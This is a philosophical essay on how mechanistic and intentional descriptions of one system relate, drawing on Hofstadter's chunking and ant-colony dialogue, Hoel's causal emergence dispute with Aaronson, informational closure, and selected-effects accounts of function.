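# Mechanistic and Intentional Descriptions of One System, and Hofstadter's Emergence Argument

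## Two ways to explain one system

A mechanistic description explains a system in terms of its parts, their states and the rules by which they change. An intentional description explains it in terms of what it believes, wants and aims at. Both seem to apply to many systems, including people, animals and, arguably, ant colonies and some computer programs. Philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists disagree about how the two descriptions fit together, and about whether a complete mechanistic description would leave anything for an intentional one to explain.

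Suppose a person gets up from a desk, crosses the room and pours a glass of water. A mechanistic explanation starts with the person's blood, which becomes saltier after some hours without drink. This draws water out of certain neurons deep in the brain, which shrink and fire faster. Their activity passes through a long chain of other neurons to the parts of the brain that control movement. Signals travel down the spinal cord, nerve endings release a chemical onto muscle fibres, the fibres contract and the legs move. Each step follows from earlier ones by physical and chemical law, and we can give this explanation without the words "thirsty" or "wants".

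The intentional explanation is shorter. The person is thirsty, believes there is a tap across the room, and goes to it because that is sensible given that thirst and belief. The word "sensible" has no counterpart in the explanation about neurons. In *The Material Mind* (2025), Max Kistler illustrates the traditional form of this contrast, which he goes on to soften, with someone telling a friend about last summer's swim in the sea. The speaker's vocal cords vibrate as physical law requires, but the speaker also picks words the friend will understand and leaves out what the friend already knows. We explain those choices by appealing to standards of rationality.

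The two accounts of the walk to the tap use different levels of description. A level of description is a vocabulary, coarse or fine, for describing a system's state and how it changes. A coarse vocabulary need not be mental. Meteorologists describe a tornado by its wind speed and path, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses the tornado to show that a person can understand one fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Mechanistic descriptions also come at several levels, since one can describe a leg by its muscles or its molecules.

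Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards one outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. The thirsty person reaches the tap from the desk or the sofa, and walks round a chair left in the way. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, it also fits a marble that ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever in the bowl it is released. Few people would say the marble wants to be there, so inferring wants and beliefs from goal-directed behaviour takes further argument.

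### Three questions

Disputes about the two descriptions often treat three separate questions as one: whether both can be true of one system, whether the higher-level description explains anything that the lower-level one does not, and whether the higher level causes anything.

A description can be true without adding to an explanation. "The glass holds a quarter of a litre" and "the glass holds 250 millilitres" are both true, but neither explains anything that the other doesn't. A description can also explain something without naming a cause. A fall in average household size helps explain why a city runs short of small flats, even though individual households rent the flats and the average household is only a statistic.

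In practice, we need the concepts of thirst and belief to explain why someone walks across a room, because nobody can calculate the walk from the positions of molecules. The harder question concerns an imagined being with unlimited memory and speed, who predicts every movement of the body from the physical facts but has no concept of thirst. This being could also work out what would have happened if the tap had been dry or the glass had been in another cupboard. The dispute is over whether the being would still miss what all those cases have in common.

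Whether a description is true and whether what it describes causes anything are harder questions to separate than they look. Kistler finds in Plato the principle that everything real can have a causal influence and everything with a causal influence is real. Someone who accepts this principle cannot hold that thirst is real but does nothing. They can keep the two questions separate only if a sentence such as "she was thirsty" can be true without her thirst being a real thing that the sentence is about.

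### Hofstadter's question

The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (born 1945) has written about these matters since the 1970s. He took a doctorate in physics in 1975 and then turned to the study of thought. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Douglas R. Hofstadter* lists him as professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. The books it lists include *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, *The Mind's I* (1981), which he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007).

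In the anniversary preface to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter (1999) says he wrote the book to address how a self can come out of "stuff that is as selfless as a stone or a puddle". His answer relies on an analogy in which molecules correspond to meaningless symbols, and selves to certain patterns among those symbols. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that a formal system of symbols can contain statements about itself, even though its designers had tried to prevent this. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter recalls being convinced that the secret of the "I" lay in this analogy, and says he first meant to call *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain". He also complains that readers liked that book for many reasons but seldom for its main point, which he restates in the later book.

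Hofstadter accepts that physical law governs the parts of the system. He wants to know what a self could be if physics leaves no gap through which one might enter.

Hofstadter presents this as a dispute between reductionism and holism. He defines reductionism as the view that one can fully understand a whole by understanding its parts and how they combine, and holism as the view that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. A reductionist would say that the neurons and their connections completely explain the walk to the tap, while a holist would say that this explanation leaves something out.

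Much here depends on what the phrase "how they combine" covers. *Emergent Properties*, an online note that shares its title with the encyclopedia entry, points out that sensible reductionists accept that things interact and spend much of their time studying the interactions. Holism is trivially true if we may list only the properties of each part taken singly, since even the pressure of a gas is something that no single molecule has. It becomes a strong claim that needs evidence if we may also list the relations between the parts.

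### How one level depends on another

Most parties to the debate agree that two people cannot differ in what they feel or believe unless they also differ physically, in their bodies or their surroundings. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter version from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. A family of higher-level properties A strongly supervenes on a family of lower-level properties B if, necessarily, whenever a thing has a property F in A, it has some property G in B such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. For example, F could be thirst and G a particular brain state. A thirsty person is in some brain state, and anyone else in exactly that state would be thirsty too.

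Although the brain state guarantees the thirst, a second person may be thirsty while in a different brain state. This is multiple realisability, the possibility that one higher-level state is made of quite different lower-level parts in different systems. Even a very specific type of headache seems compatible with many precise states of the neurons, and perhaps an animal or a machine with no human neurons could have one. A table can illustrate both ideas, with every possible physical state in the left column and the matching mental state in the right. Supervenience requires each physical state to have exactly one matching mental state, while multiple realisability means that the same mental state appears in many rows.

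Since the 1970s, philosophers have often taken multiple realisability for granted and used it to argue that no law could tie a mental state to a single kind of brain state. Kistler doubts that it is as common as they suppose. Neuroscientists study vision in macaques and cats, and learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, because they assume these animals share basic mechanisms with us, and the success of their research supports this assumption. If the same mechanism underlies an ability wherever it occurs, there could be laws linking mind and brain. But the evidence is best for simple abilities such as conditioning, and its relevance to a belief that the tap is in the corner is much less clear.

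Emergence is the appearance in a whole of orderly behaviour that none of its parts shows. A flock of birds, for example, wheels as a group, which no single bird can do. Kistler's example of a ruby extends the idea from behaviour to properties, since the crystal is red but the aluminium, oxygen and chromium in it are not. Hofstadter adds a condition about the observer. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, he describes pointing a television camera at the screen showing its picture and passing a hand in front of the lens. The picture began to throb about once a second and kept throbbing. He writes that an emergent phenomenon arises automatically from rigid rules at a lower level, but that how it does so "is not at all clear to the observer". On this definition, a phenomenon could stop being emergent once someone understood it, even if the phenomenon itself had not changed.

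Philosophers usually want a definition of emergence that does not depend on what anyone happens to know. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that exactly two forms of emergence fit the cases people care about. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical facts constitute and determine everything in nature, and strong emergence is not. A flock is a plausible case of weak emergence, because its wheeling follows from the birds and how each responds to its neighbours. In strong emergence, the lower level and its laws do not fix the higher level. A strong emergentist may well grant that everyone in a certain brain state is thirsty, but would attribute this to a further law of nature that connects that state with thirst. In a world with the same particles and physics but without that law, the same bodies would feel no thirst.

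The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of this stronger view in 1925. He held that the properties of an emergent whole cannot be deduced, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other wholes. Emergentists of the time cited chemical compounds as examples, but quantum physics later explained many of the properties they had thought inexplicable. Kistler concludes that whatever looks emergent in Broad's sense today will probably be explained later. He thinks this counts against Broad's definition but not against the reality of higher-level properties. Physicists can explain why a ruby is red without showing that its redness is unreal.

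### Four answers

Four general positions on the intentional description are available. They differ in how they answer the three questions.

| The intentional description | Can both descriptions be true? | Does it explain anything more? | Does the higher level cause anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| is eliminable | No | No, though it is convenient | No |
| is a useful way of speaking | Yes, as shorthand | Only in practice | Only in the sense that the parts do |
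| reports real patterns | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but it has no fundamentally new powers |
| reports causes of its own | Yes, but the physical one is incomplete | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers call the first position eliminativism. In Kistler's reconstruction, eliminativists argue that only what has causal effects is real, and that the effects in question all have causes in the activity of neurons. If psychological concepts have no place in a theory that reduces to neurophysiology, then it may be useful to say that someone recalled a swim, but that gives us no good reason to believe in events of recalling. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that psychological concepts have no such place. Researchers who study the mechanisms of memory are trying to find one, and where they succeed, the assumption is false.

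Someone who takes the second position keeps the sentence "she went because she was thirsty" but treats it as an abbreviation of a very long sentence about neurons. Hofstadter entertains this idea about the self. In a passage that appears in Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, he writes that the brain sees its own "I" as a mover and never considers that this "I" might be "a useful shorthand" for countless tiny entities and the chemical transactions among them. The abbreviation view is harder to defend if thirst is multiply realisable, meaning that it can take indefinitely many physical forms. The long sentence then becomes an open-ended list of alternatives, and it is no longer obvious that the short one merely abbreviates it.

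The third position, a form of weak emergence, is mainly a response to the trouble with the second. Its defenders take the stable regularities that psychologists and biologists find as a reason to count thirst and belief as no less real than the things physics describes. They add no new forces. In one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each power that a mental state has on a given occasion is identical to a power of the physical state that realises it. Defenders can still say that thirst makes a difference of its own, because the person would still have gone to the tap if a few neurons had fired differently but the thirst had remained, and would have stayed at the desk without the thirst. Critics object on grounds of economy that if the physical state already has all the power, it is unclear why we should count a second thing.

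Defenders of the fourth position reply that the higher level has powers which the parts lack. This view, called strong emergence, usually involves downward causation, the supposed influence of a higher-level state on the parts that compose it. A strong emergentist has to deny the physicalist principle that every physical effect at the fundamental level has a purely physical cause. Somewhere in the thirsty person's brain, then, a particle would move in a way that the laws of physics alone do not explain. Some philosophers accept strong emergence only in particular cases. Wilson argues that some complex systems, ordinary objects and conscious states are plausibly weakly emergent, and offers a new argument for strong emergence only in the case of free will.

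Hofstadter is hard to place among the four. He writes in *I Am a Strange Loop* that consciousness has seemed to him a kind of mirage since he was sixteen or seventeen, which suggests one of the first two positions. But he also found that he needed words like "corridor" and "galaxy" to describe what he saw on the television screen, even though a mechanical, deterministic system produced it. This is closer to the third position. Two of the book's chapters are titled "The Causal Potency of Patterns" and "On Downward Causality", but according to the cover text, the symbols in a brain only "seem" to have gained the power to push particles around.

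## A gas and a shared computer: what higher-level descriptions keep and lose

A sealed container of gas can be described at two levels. One description gives the position and velocity of every molecule. The other gives three numbers, the pressure p, the volume V and the temperature T, which obey a simple law, pV = cT, where c is a constant for a given quantity of gas. In Chapter X of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter says that this law depends on the molecular level, because physicists can derive it from the laws of molecular motion, but is also independent of that level, because anyone who knows the law can use it without thinking about molecules.

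Suppose N molecules, each of mass m, move in a cubical box with sides of length L, and let v be the part of a molecule's velocity that points towards one wall. When the molecule bounces off that wall, its momentum changes by 2mv. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v, so its average push on the wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v), or mv²/L. The pressure p is the sum of these pushes divided by the area of the wall, L². Because the molecules move equally in all three directions, this gives pV = ⅔NK, where K is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. In a dilute gas the temperature T is proportional to K, so pV = cT.

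Hofstadter says that pressure and temperature have no counterparts at the molecular level, and he is right that no single molecule has a temperature. He also says that nobody could state the law in molecular vocabulary. That is too strong, since the derivation defines both quantities using only masses, lengths and speeds. But a list of positions and velocities does not single out K from the countless other averages one could calculate. Hofstadter imagines creatures who know gases only as mathematical constructs, and says they would have to invent new concepts before they could find the law. A being that could calculate everything but had no concept of thirst would be in a similar position when it watched someone walk to a tap.

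### Chunking and its cost

Chunking is Hofstadter's word for treating many low-level items as one higher-level unit. He introduces it with research on chess that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began in the 1940s. Masters could rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, and when they made mistakes, they tended to put whole groups of pieces in the wrong place. They did no better than beginners when the pieces were scattered at random, apparently because they relied on remembering familiar groups, which a random board lacks.

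A chunk is useful only if most of what happens inside it has no effect outside it. Hofstadter takes from the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon the idea that levels can be "sealed off" from one another. Simon argued that in many complex systems the parts of a unit affect each other strongly and quickly, while separate units affect each other weakly and slowly. He pictured a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The temperature evens out within each room long before it evens out across the building, so after a while a single temperature is enough to describe each room.

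The seal between levels is rarely perfect. For example, the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure because the molecules' size and their attraction to each other begin to matter. Hofstadter accepts some leakage between neighbouring levels, so a chemist needs to know some physics, but he thinks there is almost none between distant levels. This is why people can understand each other without knowing anything about quarks.

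Chunking usually means giving up exact prediction. In Hofstadter's words, "we sacrifice determinism for simplicity". Someone who tells a joke expects the listener to laugh or not to laugh, rather than climb a flagpole, but cannot be sure which of the likely reactions will follow.

How much we lose depends on the system. In a gas, the small events cancel out. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a total of N independent contributions typically varies at random by about 1/√N of its size, so the pressure on the walls is steady to within about one part in a hundred billion. Hofstadter contrasts this with a pinball machine, where a tiny difference in the angle at which the ball hits one post can change the rest of its path. A chunked law is almost exact for the gas, but for the pinball machine it can give only the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

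A computer's wires conduct electricity predictably because the irregular motions of billions of electrons average out. But changing a single bit in a program may change the whole page the computer prints. A person's nervous system might similarly have reliable parts and still behave unpredictably as a whole. Hofstadter leaves open whether the laws of thought, if there are any, are sealed off from the activity of neurons.

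### The number that nobody stored

Near the end of the chapter, Hofstadter tells a story about a computer that many people shared. Two of its systems programmers told him that it handled up to about 35 users comfortably, but that at around that number it suddenly became so slow that people might as well go home. Hofstadter joked that they should find the place where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60, but there was no such place.

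The threshold came from the organisation of the whole system. A common cause of such a collapse is a shortage of memory. Each user's program takes up memory, and once the programs no longer fit in main memory, the computer has to keep copying data to and from a much slower disk. It can end up spending more time copying than computing. The critical number of users then depends on the amount of memory, the speed of the disk and the programs people run. No line of code contains this number, but an engineer could raise it by adding memory.

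Hofstadter calls the number an epiphenomenon, by which he means a consequence of a system's organisation that nobody built in explicitly. Philosophers usually use the word for an effect that causes nothing further. He compares the number with a sprinter's time of 9.3 seconds for 100 yards, which the sprinter can repeat although no part of the body stores it. He also suggests that a surgeon could not cure gullibility by operating on a "gullibility centre" in the brain.

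The shared computer suggests that something close to a goal could also exist without being stored anywhere. When the machine slows down, some users give up and log off, and when it speeds up again, others log on. On a busy day the number of users might therefore stay around 35, and return there after a sudden rush or a lull. The computer and its users would together show goal-directed behaviour, even though neither the machine nor any person had 35 as a target.

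An administrator could produce much the same pattern by storing a limit of 35 and refusing further logins. Changing that stored limit would take one edit, while changing the unstored one means altering the memory, the disk or the users' habits. If a person's goals are unstored in this sense, a neuroscientist who looked for a separate record of each goal would not find one, but this would not show that the person had no goals. The example also shows that such behaviour does little to prove a goal exists, since nobody would say that the computer and its users collectively want there to be 35 users.

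### Measuring what the higher level adds

Hofstadter offers no measure of how much a chunked description keeps or loses. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed one in 2013. Their theory of causal emergence uses a quantity called effective information to compare the strength of cause and effect at different levels of description.

Effective information is the average number of bits that a system's starting state gives about its next state, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. To calculate it, one imagines putting the system into each of its possible states equally often and seeing which state follows. The formula is H(E) − H(E|C), where H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state when the starting state is unknown, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty that remains when the starting state is known. Setting the states deliberately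 helps to separate causes from mere predictors. Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which could predict air conditioner sales in July without causing them.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a family of systems in which a coarser description has more effective information than a finer one. One such system has four states, A, B, C and D. If the system is in A, B or C, its next state is A, B or C, each with probability ⅓, and if it is in D, it stays there.

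If each starting state is equally likely, so is each next state, and H(E) is 2 bits. If the system starts at D, its next state is certain. If it starts at A, B or C, three next states are equally likely, which gives an uncertainty of log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. This applies to three of the four starting states, so H(E|C) is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, about 0.81 bits.

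If A, B and C are merged into one state, M, the system has two states, M and D, and each always leads to itself. If M and D are equally likely starting points, H(E) is 1 bit and H(E|C) is zero, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information because it leaves out the random shuffling among A, B and C. Hoel compares this with an error-correcting code, which lets people send messages reliably over a noisy line.

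Merging states can also lower the effective information. If we instead pair A with D and B with C, each pair leads to itself with probability ⅔ and to the other pair with probability ⅓, and the effective information drops to about 0.08 bits.

### A dispute about weights

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain from 0.81 bits to 1 bit "a normalization issue", because he thinks it comes from weighting the starting states differently in the two calculations. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, the system starts in M three-quarters of the time, but Hoel's second calculation puts it there only half the time. With the original weights of ¾ and ¼, the merged description also gives 0.81 bits. Aaronson argues that merging can never produce a gain when the weights match, because someone who knows the exact state can always work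 out the merged one and so can predict at least as well.

Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. He is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched, and he thinks this poses no problem for reductionism.

Hoel's defence is that each level needs its own experiments. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give the example of a light switch. To find out what it does, a person compares "up" with "down", as in a randomised trial, and does not count the switch's atoms. This is a sensible way to measure how strongly the switch controls the bulb. But when two levels' scores come from different experiments, it is less clear that subtracting one from the other can show that the lower-level description has missed some causation.

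Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, concede that average effective information does not rise at the higher level if one carries over the lower-level weights. But they found cases of gain in all of the dozen other measures of causation they examined, which came from philosophy, psychology and statistics. One ingredient of these measures is sufficiency, the probability that a cause produces a given effect. In the four-state system, A leads to B with probability ⅓, while M leads to M with certainty. Part of the improvement comes from predicting something less specific, since predicting that the next state will be one of three is easier than predicting which one.

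*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory so that it no longer depends on equal weights. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is high when each cause has few possible effects, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. Both are scaled by the maximum possible for the number of states, so they run from 0 to 1. For the four-state system, determinism is 1 − 1.19/2, or 0.41, and specificity is 1, so the score is 0.41. After merging, the score rises under either choice of weights.

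| Description | Effective information, equal weights | Effective information, weights carried up | 2025 score, equal weights | 2025 score, weights carried up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A, B and C merged | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.81 |

The revision answers Aaronson's objection by measuring something slightly different. When the weights on the lower-level states are carried up to the higher level, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. That is 41 per cent of the 2-bit maximum for four states and 81 per cent of the 1-bit maximum for two. The higher-level description is more efficient, but it contains nothing that the lower-level one lacks. Comolatti and Hoel mention a related criticism, that effective information measures how good a causal explanation is and does not detect additional causes.

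Hoel's original theory picked out a single best level, which could exclude the level below it. In the 2025 version, each level can add to the total. Hoel presents this as a better answer to the causal exclusion argument, according to which higher-level causes contribute nothing if the lower-level causes are complete. Jansma and Hoel extend the calculation to every possible way of grouping a system's states. Most groupings add nothing. In one five-state system, only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute to the score.

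It is unclear how the theory applies to a real gas. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, offers statistical mechanics as a typical case of causal emergence, on the ground that molecules behave randomly while thermodynamic laws are reliable. But Hoel said in an online discussion of his work that a fully time-reversible system, taken as a whole, cannot show causal emergence. An isolated gas that obeys Newton's laws is such a system. Each exact state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so the higher level has no noise to remove. The gain appears only if we treat the collisions as random or include disturbances from outside the container. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes without noise, but replies that few causal models in science are noiseless.

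### When a higher level predicts itself

In the calculation with matching weights, someone who wants to know only whether the system will next be in M or D loses nothing by forgetting which of A, B and C it is in now. Both sides of this dispute can accept that. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) works out the general conditions under which such detail can be ignored without loss.

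Rosas and colleagues call a higher level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete lower-level past would. They call it causally closed if every difference between lower-level histories that changes what the higher level will do can be seen at the higher level. Someone who can set only higher-level quantities then has as much control over those quantities' future as is possible. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, although the causal reading is guaranteed only if the lower-level description covers the whole system.

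Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure, which compares two machines, each a set of states and rules for moving between them. The first is the simplest machine that could produce the lower-level behaviour, and the second is the simplest that could produce the higher-level behaviour. The higher level is computationally closed if merging states of the first machine yields the second. For higher-level descriptions that group a system's momentary states, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. They have ordinary software in mind. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

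One of their worked examples is a simplified gas, the Ehrenfest model, in which n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays put. The full description lists the chamber of every molecule. The chunked description gives only z, the number in the left chamber. At the next step, z falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities depend on z but not on which molecules are where, so the chunked description is causally closed. With 40 molecules, it replaces over a trillion possible arrangements with 41 possible counts, and predicts future counts as well as the full description does.

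The example refines Hofstadter's remark about sacrificing determinism. Chunking always discards detail, but it need not make predictions about the chunks any worse. Knowing the location of every molecule would not make the future of z any less uncertain. However, recording only which chamber holds more molecules would make predictions worse, because this record does not distinguish a split of 21 to 19 from one of 35 to 5, and the majority is much more likely to change soon in the first case. The number of users on Hofstadter's shared computer is also an imperfect guide to its speed, because 35 people editing letters put less load on it than 35 people running large calculations.

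Closure is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways. A quantity that never changes predicts itself perfectly, and a stream of pure noise is closed because nothing at either level helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues use the machines to identify these trivial cases. Hoel objects more broadly that closure picks out accurate summaries of the lower level without measuring what they add to it.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats causal emergence as a special case of a wider theory and distinguishes two ways a summary can fail. It may be a poor guide to its own future values, or a poor substitute for the lower-level states it summarises. The Ehrenfest count does perfectly on the first test but badly on the second, since 20 molecules on each side is compatible with about 138 billion arrangements. This matters only if someone needs to know where a particular molecule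 is.

### Laws without goals

In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel says his theory of causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". Jansma and Hoel more cautiously suggest that human freedom requires the psychological level to contribute to the causal workings of the brain and body. They do not say that such a contribution is enough for freedom. So far they have tested their method only on small model systems, the largest with 40 states.

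None of these calculations distinguishes an agent from a gas. The Ehrenfest gas follows a higher-level law and even shows a kind of goal-directed behaviour. Its molecules tend towards an even split from any starting arrangement, and if someone pushes most of them into one chamber, they spread out again. But this happens only because the fuller chamber has more molecules that can leave, and it would be absurd to explain it by saying that the gas wants to be evenly spread and believes it is not.

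*Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that a person's values are ordinary macroscopic variables. On this view, values supervene on microphysics, and a high-level account may be enough to explain what a person chooses. If that is right, values are related to physics in much the same way as temperature is, so that relation cannot be what makes them values. Hofstadter looks to meaning to explain the difference. He finds meaning in the higher-level units of an ant colony, whereas the pressure of a gas has none.

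## An ant colony: purposeful behaviour from purposeless parts

"... Ant Fugue", one of the comic dialogues between the chapters of Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, features Aunt Hillary, an ant colony that can hold a conversation. An Anteater tells Achilles, a Crab and a Tortoise how he talks to her. He draws trails in damp ground with a stick, the ants follow them, new trails form, and he reads the finished pattern as her answer. The individual ants are terrified of him, but he insists that he and the colony are good friends.

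Achilles doubts that this kind of order could ever amount to conversation. He points out that the random collisions of molecules in a gas also produce order, but only in the form of a volume, a pressure and a temperature. The Anteater replies that one can understand a gas directly from its molecules, whereas nobody could understand a colony without several layers of organisation between the ants and the whole.

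### How a team reaches the right place

Each ant in the dialogue responds only to the scents and touches of the ants around it. Sometimes a few happen to start the same task, such as laying a trail. If there are enough of them, they attract others and form a team, which Hofstadter calls a signal. Otherwise, the trail fades and they wander off.

A simple model shows how a threshold like this can arise. Let x be the number of ants on a trail. Suppose each ant is equally likely to wander off, so ants leave at a rate bx, and a well-marked trail attracts disproportionately many newcomers, so ants join at a rate ax². The team grows only if ax² is greater than bx, or equivalently if x is greater than b/a. If b/a is 10, a team of nine shrinks and a team of eleven grows until the colony runs short of recruits.

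Real ants show something similar. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks studied Pharaoh's ants, whose trails evaporate unless the ants keep renewing them, in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants* (2001). Small colonies foraged in a disorganised way and larger ones formed trails. When food was hard to find without a trail, colonies of intermediate size could do either, depending on how they had started.

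Once a signal has formed, where it goes and where it stops depend on the caste distribution, meaning how many ants of each type are in each part of the nest. Suppose the signal is a team with many nurses, and it passes through a chamber that already has plenty. Nothing the ants smell or touch there prompts them to stop, so the team stays together. In a chamber with hungry larvae and few nurses, the same ants meet cues that set them to work, and the team breaks up. The team has brought nurses to a place that lacked them, although no ant had a destination and the destination was not stored anywhere else, just as the 35-user limit is not stored anywhere in the shared computer.

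There is good evidence that ants take up tasks in response to local contacts. Harvester ants send out patrollers each morning, and the foragers leave the nest only after patrollers return. Greene and Gordon (2007), in *Interaction rate informs harvester ant task decisions*, kept the patrollers away and dropped small glass beads coated with their scent into the nest entrance. The foragers came out when a bead arrived about every ten seconds, but not when the beads came much less often. To leave the nest, a forager apparently needs only frequent enough encounters with something that smells like a patroller, and no information about the weather or the food supply.

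The caste distribution has a real counterpart too. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 9* attributes much of a colony's structure to "order parameters", the proportion and physical distribution of individuals in each physiological state. In fire ants, dyed food passes quickly from the oldest larvae to the nurses and on to the queen's eggs. These larvae seem to process protein that the queen needs for laying, and her eggs become larvae, so the mix of ages in the brood affects how the colony grows. Mersch, Crespi and Keller (2013), in *Tracking individuals shows spatial fidelity is a key regulator of ant social organization*, tagged every worker in six colonies of carpenter ants and followed them for 41 days. The workers formed three groups (nurses, cleaners and foragers) that kept largely to different parts of the nest, and ants tended to move from one group to the next as they aged.

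Hofstadter's roaming teams are more fanciful. A real ant usually takes up a task because she is near it or because a nestmate recruits her, not because she belongs to a team that travels until it finds a shortage.

### Achilles asks for a yes or a no

The Tortoise guesses that a signal loses its coherence just where the colony needs ants of that type. The Anteater thinks this is natural, but Achilles doesn't, and he asks how the signal knows it has arrived. The Anteater agrees that the question is important, because answering it means explaining behaviour that is purposeful, or at least seems to be. He says that a signal appears to aim at filling a need, but that one can also look at it another way. Achilles objects that behaviour is either purposeful or it isn't.

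The Anteater then explains how the caste distribution guides the teams without any sense of purpose in the signal. Achilles agrees, and now sees the same event in two ways. From an ant's point of view, the team has no purpose. Its members meander until they feel like stopping, without planning or searching for the right direction. From the colony's point of view, the team has responded to a message written in the caste distribution, and this "looks very much like purposeful activity".

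Achilles gives up his either/or rather quickly. The Anteater has shown that no ant needs to aim at the team's destination. The team might still have an aim, just as an orchestra can play a symphony that no single violinist plays, but the Anteater hasn't shown that it does. The sea has graded the pebbles along Chesil Beach in southern England by size, from pea-sized at one end to potato-sized at the other. This looks like deliberate sorting, but nobody thinks the waves had a purpose. If signals have a purpose and waves don't, something other than their appearance must make the difference.

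### The Crab and the Anteater disagree

The Crab asks what would happen if the caste distribution were random. The Anteater answers that signals would still form and dissolve, but the colony would not last long. The Crab concludes that colonies survive because their caste distribution has meaning, and that "you lose explanatory power" if you leave out the higher level, because this meaning is invisible at the lower levels.

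Another story in the dialogue supports part of this. Aunt Hillary's ants once belonged to a different colony, a gifted mathematician called Johant Sebastiant Fermant. A sudden storm scattered the ants and destroyed their organisation, although they survived by clinging to bits of grass and wood. The same ants eventually formed a new colony, Aunt Hillary, who has a different character and no gift for mathematics.

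Both examples show that arrangement matters, which a sensible reductionist already accepts. The Crab also needs to claim that the arrangement has meaning, and the best evidence for this is that whether an arrangement is good or bad depends on conditions outside the nest. A nest with many foragers near the entrance does well when there is food outside and badly when there is a predator. A colony therefore stays alive because its caste distribution matches the world, and no inventory of the nest alone would reveal that match, even if it listed every ant's position.

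A reductionist can reply by adding the food and the predator to the inventory. Someone with this larger inventory could predict which colonies die, but might still miss what the survivors have in common, like the imagined being with no concept of thirst. William Davis, who reviewed *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for a philosophy journal, describes a similar loss in Hofstadter's treatment of thought, where a description at the level of neurons leaves out the fact that thoughts represent things.

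The Anteater replies differently, asking the Crab to imagine a film of the whole of evolution, sped up about a billion times. The mechanisms of the colony would then appear as natural responses to outside pressures, much as bubbles in boiling water are responses to heat. Nobody finds meaning or purpose in bubbles. Even a large bubble owes its existence to molecules, and the same goes for colonies and their teams. Viewing evolution from far enough away can "drain the whole colony of meaning and purpose".

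Achilles reminds the Anteater that he claims to chat with Aunt Hillary. The Anteater denies any inconsistency. He finds it hard to keep such an enormous timescale in mind, so he usually thinks about the here and now, and then he describes things in terms of purpose again. He does the same when he thinks about brains, including his own. On this view, purpose is a convenience for those who cannot keep the whole timescale in mind, which is close to the position that intentional description is a useful way of speaking.

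### Why a signal is not like a bubble

The comparison with bubbles leaves out a difference in why bubbles and signals exist. Bubbles form in boiling water because the water is hot, not because earlier bubbles carried heat to the surface. The effects of earlier signals, however, help explain later ones. Teams that delivered nurses to hungry larvae helped their colonies raise more young queens, and the queens passed on the tendencies that lead ants to form such teams and to break them up.

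Selected-effects accounts use this difference to define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. They developed from an early formula that the philosopher Larry Wright gave in *Functions* (1973): the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. By this test, hearts are for pumping blood and not for making noise, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Signals are likewise for breaking up near a shortage.

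Wright's formula also fits some cases that involve no function. The philosopher Mark Bedau discusses a stick that drifts down a stream and gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash is a consequence of its being there, yet holding itself against the rock is not the stick's function. Later versions, by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander among others, avoid this problem by requiring a history of copying and selection for the effect, and the stick has no such history.

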